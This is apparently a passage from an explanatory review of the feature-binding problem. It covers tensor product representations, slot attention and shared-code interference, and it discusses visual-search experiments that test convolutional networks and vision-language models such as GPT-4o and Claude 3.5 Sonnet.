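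One objection is that neurons also fire more for other reasons, such as high contrast. A bright blue circle might activate its neurons as strongly as attention activates those for a dim red square. Roelfsema replies that attention affects some V1 neurons strongly and others hardly at all, so comparing the two groups could distinguish the effects of attention from those of contrast. I think a more important limitation is that most of these experiments test which lines or regions form one object, so they are less direct evidence about how the brain assigns a colour to a shape.

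### Adding up products of vectors

In 1990, Smolensky introduced the *tensor product representation*, which uses two kinds of vectors, or lists of numbers. *Fillers* describe content, and *roles* show where each piece of content belongs. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one list by every number in the other and arrange the results in a grid, called an *outer product*. We then add the grids for all the bindings in the scene.

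For the two pictures, we can use the colours as roles and the shapes as fillers. Let red be (1, 1), blue (1, −1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). If we only added these four vectors, the total would be (3, 1) for both pictures. The outer products give different totals:

| | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Outer product for red, by row | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) |
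| Outer product for blue, by row | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| Sum, by row | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) |
| Red vector times the sum | (2, 0), twice "square" | (0, 2), twice "circle" |

The last row shows how to recover the red object's shape. Multiplying the sum by the red vector removes everything bound to blue, because the red and blue vectors are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). This leaves the red object's shape, doubled because of the red vector's length. The result is exact even though every number in the grid may mix information about both objects.

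Colour is a poor choice of role if two objects can be the same colour. In a scene with a large red square and a small red circle, looking up "red" would return large, small, square and circle added together, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Giving each object its own role, such as a position or an arbitrary label, and using its full list of features as the filler is safer. With four roles and 50 features, the grid has 4 × 50 = 200 numbers. Multiplying all five feature dimensions together would instead require 100,000, as many as the conjunctive code.

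Exact recovery requires the role vectors to be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of four numbers each can therefore keep at most four objects apart. With more objects, or with roles that are too alike, information about one object mixes with what is recovered about another, which is one drawback of sharing units between objects.

The main objection, similar to the one against synchrony, is that the arithmetic shows how a network could store and retrieve a binding but not how it would find the pairs in an image. We chose the pairs ourselves in the example. Greff and colleagues also point out that any later process has to unbind the grid before it can use a single object. They note that researchers have built similar mechanisms into networks that reason about language, so the idea has had some practical use, though mostly outside vision.

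### A separate slot for each object

If the role vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, each row of the grid contains only one object. These rows are called *slots*. One slot would hold "red, square" and another "blue, circle". All slots use the same format, so a network can compare the objects' colours directly.

Psychology has a parallel idea, the *object file*, which Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs described in 1992. An object file is a temporary record that collects information about one object, and a viewer can update it as the object moves or changes. The file's identity can't depend on the object's features, since these may all change. Greff and colleagues give the extreme example of a fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog. Feature integration theory explains how attention might join the features that go into a file, and the file then keeps them together.

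A network needs only a few slots, but it has to decide what goes into each one. Reserving each slot for a location brings back the problems of location maps. Reserving each slot for a category fails when a scene contains two objects of the same kind. If the slots are interchangeable, nothing prevents them all from storing the same object.

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, solved this by making the slots compete. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a set of embeddings, each with a code for its position. Slot attention then works as follows:

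1. It fills every slot with random numbers drawn from the same learned distribution, so that no two slots start out identical.
2. It computes a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each image embedding, and scores how well every query matches every key.
3. For each image embedding, it turns the scores into weights that add up to one *across the slots*. If one slot claims more of a patch, the others get less.
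4. It gives each slot the weighted average of the values it has claimed, and a small learned network uses this average to update the slot.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually for three rounds in total.

Step 3 is the important difference from attention in a standard transformer, where each query's weights add up to one across the inputs. Under that rule, two slots could both put nearly all their weight on the red square and almost none on the blue circle.

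A simplified calculation shows how the competition separates the objects. Suppose two patches of an image show a red square and two show a blue circle. By chance, slot A starts as 60 percent red square and 40 percent blue circle, and slot B starts with the reverse. Let each patch's score for a slot be five times the share of the slot's content that matches the patch, and let each weighted average replace the slot's old content. A red patch then scores 3 for slot A and 2 for slot B. The standard way to convert scores to weights is the *softmax*, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. It gives slot A 73 percent of the red patch.

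| | Red square in slot A | Blue circle in slot A | Red square in slot B | Blue circle in slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| After round 2 | 91% | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| After round 3 | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |

The random start matters because if both slots had started at 50 percent, they would have stayed there. Locatello and colleagues saw a similar progression in their trained model. After one round, some slots still covered parts of several objects, but by the second they had begun to specialise.

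One version of the model learned without labels, by rebuilding each picture from its slots. Its score measured how closely the regions drawn by the slots matched the true outlines of the objects, with 0 for random grouping and 100 for a perfect match. On computer-generated scenes of up to six simple solids, the model scored 98.8, while a similar network without competition between slots scored 60.4. With more slots, the model also handled scenes of up to ten objects, although its training scenes had contained at most six.

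These scores measure segregation more than the binding of colour to shape. A second experiment is closer to the problem of the two pictures. The network had to list the objects in a scene, and an answer counted only if the shape, colour, size and material all matched the same object, so a network that mixed up the colours of two objects would lose credit for them. Slot attention matched or beat the best earlier method of its kind, which used a much deeper image network. This is good evidence that slots can hold bound features, at least when the objects are few and clearly drawn.

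Real photographs are harder. Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. It scored only 69.4 on overlapping white shapes against black, where it couldn't use colour to separate them. It is also less clear what counts as an object in a photograph. Depending on the task, a network might reasonably give a bicycle and its rider one slot or two, or give each wheel its own slot. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) still builds on the 2020 mechanism to try to extend slots to real scenes.

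Vision-language models usually receive spatial tokens rather than slots. Spatial tokens are a little like slots, since they share a format and each can hold several features at once. But a token at an edge may cover two objects, and the design doesn't require the network to gather each object's features in one place. Whether the network learns to keep the objects' features separate depends on its training.

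## Why shared feature codes interfere

Developers train vision-language models on huge and varied collections of images, which favours codes that carry over to new objects. Frankland, Webb and Cohen, in *No Coincidence, George* (2021), argue that a system that builds its codes for many objects from the same parts generalises well but can represent only a few objects at once without confusing them. If they are right, binding errors are a side effect of the sharing that helps these models generalise.

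### What a code gains and loses by sharing

Suppose a network has to learn about objects in ten colours and ten shapes. With a compositional code, ten well-chosen objects can cover every colour and shape, and what the network learns about red objects carries over to new shapes. With a conjunctive code, it has to learn each of the 100 combinations separately, but several objects can appear together without interfering.

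Frankland and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why people have similar limits on how many items they can hold in short-term memory, how many tones they can reliably identify and how many objects they can count at a glance. They think all three limits come from codes built to generalise. The psychologist George Miller noticed the similarity in 1956 but attributed it to coincidence.

The model is a *Hopfield network*, a memory in which every unit connects to every other. It learns codes for locations and colours slowly and reuses them in every scene, while fast-changing connections record which colour is where. Given a location, the network settles into a pattern that indicates the colour there. It starts to make many more errors when the number of coloured squares rises from three to four, much as people do when they try to remember such displays.

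A simplified calculation shows why errors grow with the number of objects. Suppose the codes for any two locations overlap by 30 percent. Looking up one location returns its own colour at a strength of 1, plus the colour at every other location at 0.3. With one red square and two blue ones, looking up the red square's location returns red at 1 and blue at 0.6, so the answer is correct. With four blue squares, blue reaches 1.2 and the memory gives the wrong colour. If the location codes didn't overlap, this error would never happen, but nothing the network learned about one location would carry over to its neighbours.

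Such a network can represent far more states than it can hold at once. A set of 256 two-valued units has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible states, but Frankland and colleagues estimate that a Hopfield network of this size could hold only about 16 of them at a time.

The model shows that reusable codes can produce human-like limits, but some of this limit may come from its memory, a Hopfield network. Hopfield networks are known for their low capacity, and other researchers have designed versions that hold more, so a different memory with the same codes might have a different limit. The match with human data also depends on the size of the codes for colour and location, which Frankland and colleagues had to estimate.

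In a revised manuscript, Frankland, Webb and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the problem. A system can process objects one at a time, or it can build conjunctive codes for combinations that it often encounters. They think people build such codes when they practise a task. But Tse and colleagues found that practice at visual search transferred to unpractised conjunctions, which suggests that this practice works in some other way.

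### A formal version

*Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) expresses the trade-off as a set of theorems. A system sees two items and then a third, called the probe. In the *generalisation* test, it has to choose the item more similar to the probe. In the *identification* test, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the system has to choose that item.

In the simplest case, the system treats any two stimuli within a certain distance of each other as alike and any two further apart as unrelated. Let *b* be the share of all possible stimuli within this distance of a given stimulus, and assume *b* is the same for every stimulus.

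- **Identification.** The system is unsure only if the other item also seems to match the probe, which happens with probability *b*. It then guesses and is wrong half the time, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*/2.
- **Generalisation.** The system knows the answer if exactly one item is close enough to the probe, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is therefore 1/2 + *b*(1 − *b*).

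With *n* items, identification accuracy becomes (1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>)/(*nb*). The table gives the results for three values of *b*.

| Share of stimuli treated as alike (*b*) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 25% | 69% | 88% | 68% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

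Raising *b* from 10 to 50 percent improves generalisation by 16 percentage points but lowers identification accuracy among eight items from 71 to 25 percent. Raising *b* above 50 percent makes both worse. For displays with many items, identification accuracy is close to 1/(*bn*), where *n* is the number of items, so doubling *n* roughly halves accuracy. Under these assumptions, the curve is the same for colours, positions or any other stimuli.

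The trade-off depends on the system failing to distinguish small differences in similarity between distant things. A system with perfect precision could do both tasks perfectly, because it could still tell which of two very weak similarities was stronger. Frankland and colleagues found that very little noise is enough to bring the trade-off back. They had added no noise in an earlier set of simulations, and the computer's rounding errors were enough to produce it.

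Nurisso and colleagues also tested trained networks. They fine-tuned an image-recognition network on photographs of birds to identify species and to judge which species were more closely related. Giving the second task more weight improved those judgements but worsened identification. They then asked two vision-language models which of four shapes in the corners of an image was closest to a red cross, and accuracy fell once the cross was too far away. This suggests the models have limited resolution, but it doesn't test the trade-off. In the 2026 version of *Bound by Semanticity*, they acknowledge that they have not yet shown the trade-off in large vision-language models.

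A bigger limitation for the binding problem is that the theorems assume non-compositional codes, in which each item is a single point and errors occur because two points are close together, as when someone confuses red with orange. But someone who reports a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle has not confused red with blue. The theorems support the idea that overlapping codes limit how many items a system can handle, but they don't prove that reusing features must cause binding errors. Slots are a counterexample to that claim, since they share one code for red and still keep objects apart.

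### Arguing from errors to the code

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, reason in the opposite direction, from a model's errors to its code. Their argument has three premises:

1. Vision-language models make more mistakes when the objects in a scene share features in ways that allow wrong combinations. An example is a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where a model might report a yellow X.
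2. These mistakes are binding errors, in which the model has registered the right features but assigned them to the wrong objects.
3. If the model had a conjunctive code, the objects would not interfere with each other, and there would be no binding errors.

They conclude that the models have compositional codes, perhaps because the training data forced the models to generalise. It would be surprising to learn this from a failure, since researchers usually look for evidence of compositional codes in what a model does well.

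The first premise has experimental support, but the second is less secure because errors in perceiving shapes can look like binding errors. A model that misread the yellow triangle as an X would report a yellow X without moving a feature from one object to another. Campbell and colleagues scored descriptions by how far they differed from the true scene, so their score counts misread shapes and missing objects along with binding errors.

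Treisman and Schmidt compared wrong combinations of features that were present with other kinds of error, and the same comparison helps when testing a model. Suppose objects can have one of four colours and one of four shapes, and a scene contains a red square and a blue circle. Of the 14 possible objects that are absent, only the red circle and the blue square combine features from the scene. A model that added absent objects at random would choose one of these two about 14 percent of the time. A much higher rate would be evidence against random error, though a tendency to confuse particular shapes could also raise it.

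The third premise holds only if each unit in the conjunctive code responds to one combination and nothing else. Real units may be less selective. Suppose a "red circle" unit responds at full strength to a red circle and more weakly to anything else that is red or a circle. If its response to a scene is the sum of its responses to the objects, a red square and a blue circle will each add to that response.

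| Unit | Response if partial matches count 0 | Response if they count 0.3 | Response if they count 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square (present) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle (absent, but both features are present) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Red triangle (absent, one feature is present) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Green triangle (absent, neither feature is present) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each partial match counts 0.5, the code loses the pairings, because the "red circle" unit responds as strongly as the "red square" unit. Units like these only add a colour signal to a shape signal, so they carry the same information as a compositional code. When each partial match counts 0.3, the code still records the pairings, since present objects score 1 and wrong combinations score 0.6. But with added noise, the code is more likely to falsely report a red circle than a red or green triangle. A conjunctive code that records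 the correct pairings can therefore produce the same errors that Campbell and colleagues attribute to a compositional code.

A poor readout can produce these errors without any noise. If the next stage of the network reports every object whose unit responds above 0.5, it will report a red circle every time. With a cutoff of 0.8, it will make no mistakes, although the code is the same. Huang and colleagues' definition of binding avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on what the code contains.

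Some evidence suggests that readout matters in practice. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that language models fail more often to combine two pieces of knowledge when the models' internal representations of them point in similar directions. Earlier theory implied that an ideal decoder could recover overlapping features as long as only a few were active at once. The information may therefore still be present when the models fail, and they may just be worse than an ideal decoder at extracting it. The tasks used text, such as questions that require two linked facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about vision.

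Campbell and colleagues' argument more convincingly supports a weaker conclusion, that a model's representations of objects with shared features probably overlap if it often reports wrong combinations of features that are present. Such errors don't establish whether the code also fails to record which features belong together. Campbell and colleagues could not examine the internal representations of most of the models they tested, because these were proprietary.

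### Comparing embeddings with two ideal patterns

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined the embeddings of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used images of single letters in four colours (red, green, blue and purple) and four shapes (L, T, H and E), with each of the 16 combinations shown at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the embedding of the patch containing the letter over all positions. They then correlated every pair of averaged embeddings, which gave a 16 × 16 table of similarities at each layer, and averaged the tables across layers.

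They used *representational similarity analysis* to compare this table with two ideal ones. In the compositional ideal, objects that share one feature have an intermediate similarity. In the conjunctive ideal, every object is similar only to itself. The model's table correlated 0.93 with the compositional ideal and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

The second figure may look like evidence that the code is partly conjunctive, but the two ideals are themselves correlated. Suppose the compositional ideal gives a similarity of 1 to identical objects, ½ to objects that share one feature and 0 to the rest, while the conjunctive ideal gives 1 to identical objects and 0 to all others. Each row of the table then looks like this:

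| Pair of objects | Cells per row | Compositional ideal | Conjunctive ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share colour or shape | 6 | ½ | 0 |
| Share neither | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The average value is 1/4 in the compositional ideal and 1/16 in the conjunctive one. Their variances are 3/32 and 15/256, and their covariance is 3/64, which gives a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63. A perfectly compositional code would therefore score 0.63 on the conjunctive ideal, the same as Qwen did.

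The overlap comes entirely from the diagonal of the table, where each object is compared with itself. Those cells equal 1 for any code, so they can't show which kind the model has. Without them, the ideal conjunctive code has 0 in every cell and can't be correlated with anything. The remaining cells are informative because objects sharing one feature had more similar embeddings than objects sharing none.

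We can also calculate the scores of other codes. The "partly selective" code below is the one from the previous example that counts partial matches as 0.3, extended to 16 units.

| Code or model | Correlation with compositional ideal | Correlation with conjunctive ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly compositional code | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Perfectly conjunctive code | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Partly selective conjunctive code | 1.00 | 0.69 |
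| Code for colour alone | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Qwen's scores are strong evidence against a perfectly conjunctive code. But the partly selective code scores 0.997 on the compositional ideal even though it records which features go together, so the analysis can't distinguish it from a truly compositional code. Gemma's result is weaker still, since a code that ignored shape would score higher than Gemma on the compositional ideal. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the compositional score was higher throughout the layers of all three models, but this comparison has the same limits.

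The images also contained only one object each, so the model could not assign one object's features to another. Averaging over positions removed most of the information about location, which a model might use to keep objects apart. The analysis shows that Qwen represents a red T and a red L similarly, but not what happens to their features when both are in the same image.

### Attention to similar distractors

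A second analysis by Haputhanthri and colleagues used crowded displays of 50 objects each: one target, 16 or 17 distractors with the target's colour, about as many with its shape, and about as many with neither. They measured Qwen's attention to each group during the search. Among the distractors, attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. They concluded that binding errors arise because overlapping representations compete for attention.

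The result fits that explanation, but Guided Search predicts the same pattern in people who bind every item correctly. Paying more attention to red L's and green T's when looking for a green L is sensible if the next step can reject them. An average over each group of objects can't show that this attention causes errors. Researchers would need to find that the model makes more mistakes when similar distractors get more attention, or change the attention and see whether the answers change.

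*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) links overlap to errors more directly. In three vision-language models with different designs, error rates on scenes with several objects rose with the interference between the models' internal vectors for the concepts involved. The trade-off predicts this pattern, and finding it in three designs makes it less likely to be a quirk of one. But the analysis covered only the vision component's output, so it doesn't show how much the language model adds to the errors or could do to correct them.

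## Conjunction search as an accuracy test of vision-language models

Outside researchers can't examine the embeddings of most commercial vision-language models, so they test the whole system by its answers. They commonly borrow a search display from psychology, vary the number of items and count the errors. If a model stays accurate in feature search but makes more errors in conjunction search as items are added, it resembles people who see a display only briefly. Researchers first tried this on smaller image-recognition networks, and the results depended heavily on how they trained them.

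### Early tests on convolutional networks

Before vision transformers, most image-recognition systems were *convolutional neural networks*, which pass small filters over an image in many layers. *Capacity limitations of visual search in deep convolutional neural networks* (Poder, 2017) tested three that had already learned to recognise objects. In some displays, the target had a simple feature that pops out for people, while in others it differed from the distractors only in the arrangement of its parts, which makes people's search slow. The networks had similar capacity limits in both cases, so they did not reproduce the human difference between easy and hard searches.

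In *Convolutional neural networks performing a visual search task show attention-like limits*, Nicholson and Prinz (2019) repeated Poder's training method with AlexNet and VGG16 and got a more human-like result. As set size grew, accuracy fell least in feature search, slightly more in conjunction search, and most when only the arrangement of parts distinguished the target.

The networks' accuracy on single-item displays peaked after a few rounds of training, but their accuracy on eight-item displays had not levelled off when training ended. Larger displays are more varied, so a network needs more examples of them. On a five-by-five grid, there are 25 ways to place one item but more than a million ways to place eight. When Nicholson and Prinz improved the learning rate and included more large displays, the effect of set size became much smaller.

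Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, extended this to four networks. They froze the feature-extracting layers of networks already trained to classify photographs, faces or chest X-rays, then trained only the last layers to classify the target as present or absent. These networks became less accurate as the number of items increased. VGG16's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.5 percent with one item to 79.3 percent with eight. Networks trained only on search displays were nearly always close to perfect at every set size, even in conjunction search.

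A convolutional network can therefore do conjunction search without performing worse as items are added. Performance did fall with added items when a network had to reuse features it had learned for another purpose, and a vision-language model given a search display is in much the same position. The near-perfect networks may not have solved the binding problem, because their conjunction target was always a red vertical bar and a detector for that one combination would have been enough.

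Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. When Nicholson and Prinz built the same VGG16 network into an *object detector*, a system that draws boxes around objects, it found the target every time with up to eight items. But this test was much more lenient than a single yes-or-no answer, because the detector could propose up to 1,000 boxes and they counted the target as found if any box overlapped it by more than half.

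*CNN-based search model underestimates attention guidance by simple visual features* (Poder, 2021) reports that a model of attention based on features from convolutional networks made too little use of simple features to match human accuracy in feature and conjunction search.

### Present-or-absent search in the models of 2024

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave search displays to four vision-language models: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have built on the design. Each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images also contained the target. There were 1,000 images for each of the four kinds of display:

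| Display | Distractors | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Feature search, flat shapes | Red circles | Green circle |
| Feature search, 3D scenes | Green spheres | Red sphere |
| Conjunction search, flat shapes | Red L's and green T's | Green L |
| Conjunction search, 3D scenes | Green spheres and red cubes | Red sphere |

All four models were perfect in feature search, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, they were about 90 percent correct with five objects and became much less accurate as the number of objects rose. Guessing would give 50 percent. An older open model, LLaVA-1.5, performed so poorly that Campbell and colleagues reported its results separately.

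The two kinds of search differed in more than the need for binding, and *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) criticised the lack of a matched comparison. The feature displays had only one kind of distractor, and the models needed only colour to answer. The flat conjunction displays had two kinds, and the models also had to tell an L from a T. In a control experiment, Campbell and colleagues changed the colours from trial to trial and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether all the shapes were the same colour. The results were the same as in the original feature search, but these displays still had only one kind of distractor.

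Results in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the shapes made a large difference. Izadi and colleagues used Campbell and colleagues' image generator but scored the answers differently, because weaker models often answered "absent" whatever the image contained. Always answering "absent" gets half of the answers right. They therefore combined accuracy on target-present trials (*P*) and target-absent trials (*A*) into the harmonic mean, 2*PA*/(*P* + *A*), which is zero if either accuracy is zero. A model with 32 percent accuracy on target-present trials and 95 percent on target-absent trials would score 0.48, although its average accuracy would be about 64 percent.

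| Objects | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, 3D | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Both versions require a model to pair two colours with two shapes, so colour–shape binding alone can't explain why the flat version was so much harder. A likely reason is that spheres and cubes are easier to distinguish than L's and T's, which are made of the same two strokes. Errors on the flat displays may therefore include many misread letters. GPT-4o's average score on these displays rose from 0.48 to 0.73 when Izadi and colleagues drew three horizontal lines across the image and told the model to scan it in order.

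Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe each shape and its colour before giving a final answer, which complicates the comparison with people who see a display briefly. A model that writes such a list can deal with the items one at a time, so this was not a pure test of what it could take in at once. Writing the list could also introduce errors, since a model might leave out some of the 50 items or describe one twice.

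### Feature triplets, counting and split scenes

Campbell and colleagues wanted to know whether errors depended on which features the objects shared, as well as on the number of objects. They measured feature sharing by counting *feature triplets*. A triplet is any three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, the green X, green triangle and yellow triangle that might lead a model to report a yellow X form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles.

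The same four models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat objects or 8 to 12 3D ones. Campbell and colleagues then counted the changes needed to correct each list. Errors increased with the number of triplets and with the number of objects. Four text-to-image models, including DALL-E 3, showed a similar pattern when people compared the generated pictures with the scenes the models had been told to draw.

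This is good evidence that shared features make a scene harder to describe, but a triplet count is not a count of possible illusory conjunctions. The two can even move in opposite directions:

| Scene | Feature triplets | Absent objects that a wrong pairing could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 0 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle, green star | 0 | 6 |
| Green X, green triangle, yellow triangle | 1 | 1 |
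| Green X, green triangle, yellow X, yellow triangle | 4 | 0 |

More errors in scenes with more triplets do not necessarily mean that a model is pairing more colours with the wrong shapes. The standard example of the binding problem has no triplets, yet swapping the colours would produce two wrong objects. In the last scene, any three of the four objects form a triplet, but the scene already contains every combination of the colours and shapes, so a wrong pairing could only duplicate an object that is already there.

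The counting test used images of 1 to 20 objects. The models were very accurate with up to five objects, but accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. People have a similar limit of about four to six when they judge a number at a glance. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and its own shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, which is weaker between objects with different features because their representations overlap less in a shared code.

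Exchanging features between identical objects changes nothing, so colour–shape binding errors can't explain why identical objects were the hardest to count. The models seem to have had difficulty keeping the objects themselves apart. The instructions could also have produced the pattern, because the models again had to describe each object before giving the total. It is much harder to tell which objects have already been listed when they are twelve identical red circles than when they have distinct descriptions, such as "red star" and "blue heart".

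If several objects in one image interfere with each other, dividing them among separate images should improve accuracy. To test this, Campbell and colleagues gave the models 200 analogy problems. In each, the models had to choose which of two pairs of coloured shapes matched the relations in a source pair, such as "same shape, different colour". The three pairs appeared either together in one image or each in its own image. Other questions tested whether the models could compare two objects or report their features. The table gives the percentage correct with one image, then with separate images.

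| Model | Solving the analogy | Comparing two objects | Listing all features | Naming one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91 → 99 | 80 → 91 | 85 → 100 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-4o | 99 → 100 | 88 → 98 | 97 → 100 | 86 → 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 → 60 | 84 → 89 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 |

Separate images helped most when GPT-4v listed all the features, which is also the task here closest to a test of binding. Gemini listed every colour and shape correctly from a single image but solved only 56 percent of the analogies, where guessing would give 50 percent, so its difficulty with the analogies probably wasn't in binding the features. Separate images may also have helped for reasons other than reduced interference, since they show which objects form a pair and may give the model more patches per object.

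### Finding the location of a target

Burden and colleagues published their study in October 2025, but their main models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, were also from 2024. The target was always present, and they asked the models which quarter of the image contained it, so a model could not do well by favouring "absent", and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. They also told the models to begin with the answer, which makes this a better test of a single pass than one that asks for a description first.

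Ninety people did the same tasks online, 30 in each. The displays disappeared after 1.5 seconds, or after 3 seconds in the hardest task, so Burden and colleagues could compare people and models by accuracy.

In the first task, the target was a circle larger than the others, with up to 49 distractors. GPT-4o found 83 percent of the largest targets, and its accuracy did not fall significantly as the display grew. It found 72 percent of medium targets and 43 percent of small ones, and set size clearly affected its accuracy on the small ones. People found 96, 88 and 59 percent. A search that depends on a single feature can therefore be hard for both GPT-4o and people if the target differs only slightly from the distractors. Claude's accuracy fell as set size increased, even for large targets, and Llama did poorly throughout.

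The second task used the digits 2 and 5, drawn as on a digital clock so that they were mirror images, with up to 99 distractors. Burden and colleagues turned each digit to a random angle. In feature search, the target had a unique colour. In the *shape* search, all the digits were the same colour, so finding a 2 among 5s depended on the arrangement of their strokes. In the *shape–colour* search, the target might be a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. The next table gives overall accuracy, which for the models is the average of their results for the four quarters.

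| | Feature search | Shape search | Shape–colour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 56% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 59% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 55% | 42% | 31% |

GPT-4o showed the expected pattern, with accuracy staying flat in feature search and declining in the other two. In the last two columns, people did slightly better when the digits came in two colours, while all three models did worse. People could perhaps ignore the digits in the wrong colour, as Guided Search predicts. A larger share of the displays people saw were small, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the models', but this should not change which of the two searches was more accurate. The prompts might contribute to the difference, because the wording for the shape–colour search did not explain how the distractors differed from the target.

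The third task was to find a shaded sphere lit from the opposite direction to the rest. People find this easier when the light comes from above or below than from the side, and they notice a sphere lit from below especially well. GPT-4o had the same tendencies. It found 73 percent of targets lit from below and 55 percent of those lit from above, while people found 91 and 81 percent. This suggests that the model had learned something about how light usually falls, but the task is a weak test of binding, since neither people nor GPT-4o showed the usual steep decline in accuracy as spheres were added.

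Models also tended to choose the same quarter repeatedly when a task was difficult. In the shape–colour search, GPT-4o chose the top right on 48 percent of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the bottom left on 58 percent, although the targets were spread about evenly across the quarters. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the bottom right on 96 percent.

When Burden and colleagues asked for exact coordinates instead, that format caused other problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give coordinates for 39 percent of the small circles, and Llama gave points outside the image for 53 percent of the large ones. Those answers counted as large errors, but they don't show that the models had confused the target with a distractor.

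### Training a model to search

Practice improves people's conjunction search, so Burden and colleagues tried *fine-tuning* GPT-4o, which means training it further on a particular task, using examples of the shape search labelled with the correct quarter. Average accuracy rose from about 57 percent to 67 percent after 10 examples, 80 percent after 100 and 83 percent after 1,000. The training displays had no more than 49 distractors, but accuracy also improved on displays with 50 to 99. Accuracy still declined with set size, so the target did not pop out. When the model went through the 1,000 examples more than once, it began to give nonsensical answers.

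The improvement carried over to finding a T among L's, particularly in large displays, but not to the shape–colour search with the original digits. The fine-tuned model more likely got better at using the arrangement of strokes than learned a general way to bind features, because general binding should have improved the shape–colour search too. Fine-tuning also removed most of GPT-4o's preference for certain quarters of the display in the shape search, so some of the gain there may have come from a change in how it chose an answer.

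Burden and colleagues also looked for differences inside Llama 3.2 90B, whose internal values researchers can inspect. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a frozen network's embeddings to test what can be read from them. Probes could detect the information needed for feature search in earlier layers than the information needed for the two conjunction searches. The shape–colour search required much deeper layers than the shape search, even though Llama was not very accurate on either.

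This fits the idea that combining features takes more processing. But the probes read the language model's embeddings at the last token of the prompt, so a late result could also mean that the information was slow to reach that token. Burden and colleagues sampled 300 images per experimental condition and kept 60 of them for testing. With so few test images, chance alone can shift a probe's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so small differences between layers are hard to interpret.

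### Larger displays and better controls

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared models with 1,250 people. In August 2025, they tested three lightweight Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. The models had to answer with only 0 for "absent" or 1 for "present", so they could not describe the items first.

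The target was always a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in the 3D version. The displays used nine sets of distractors and seven set sizes, from 4 to 256 items. With 25 arrangements of each display, this came to 6,300 images. Zhang and colleagues queried each model ten times per image, adding one to ten dots to the prompt for some variation. The table groups the nine conditions and summarises the models' average results.

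| Distractors (flat version) | What sets the target apart | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circles; blue squares; or both | Colour | Under 5% at every set size |
| Yellow circles; or yellow and blue circles | Shape | Few, but more in large 3D displays |
| Textured yellow squares | Material | Missed about half of the targets at 256 items |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Colour and shape together | Few missed targets, but over 50% wrong on target-absent trials at 256 items |
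| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Colour and shape together | 40–50% overall in large displays |
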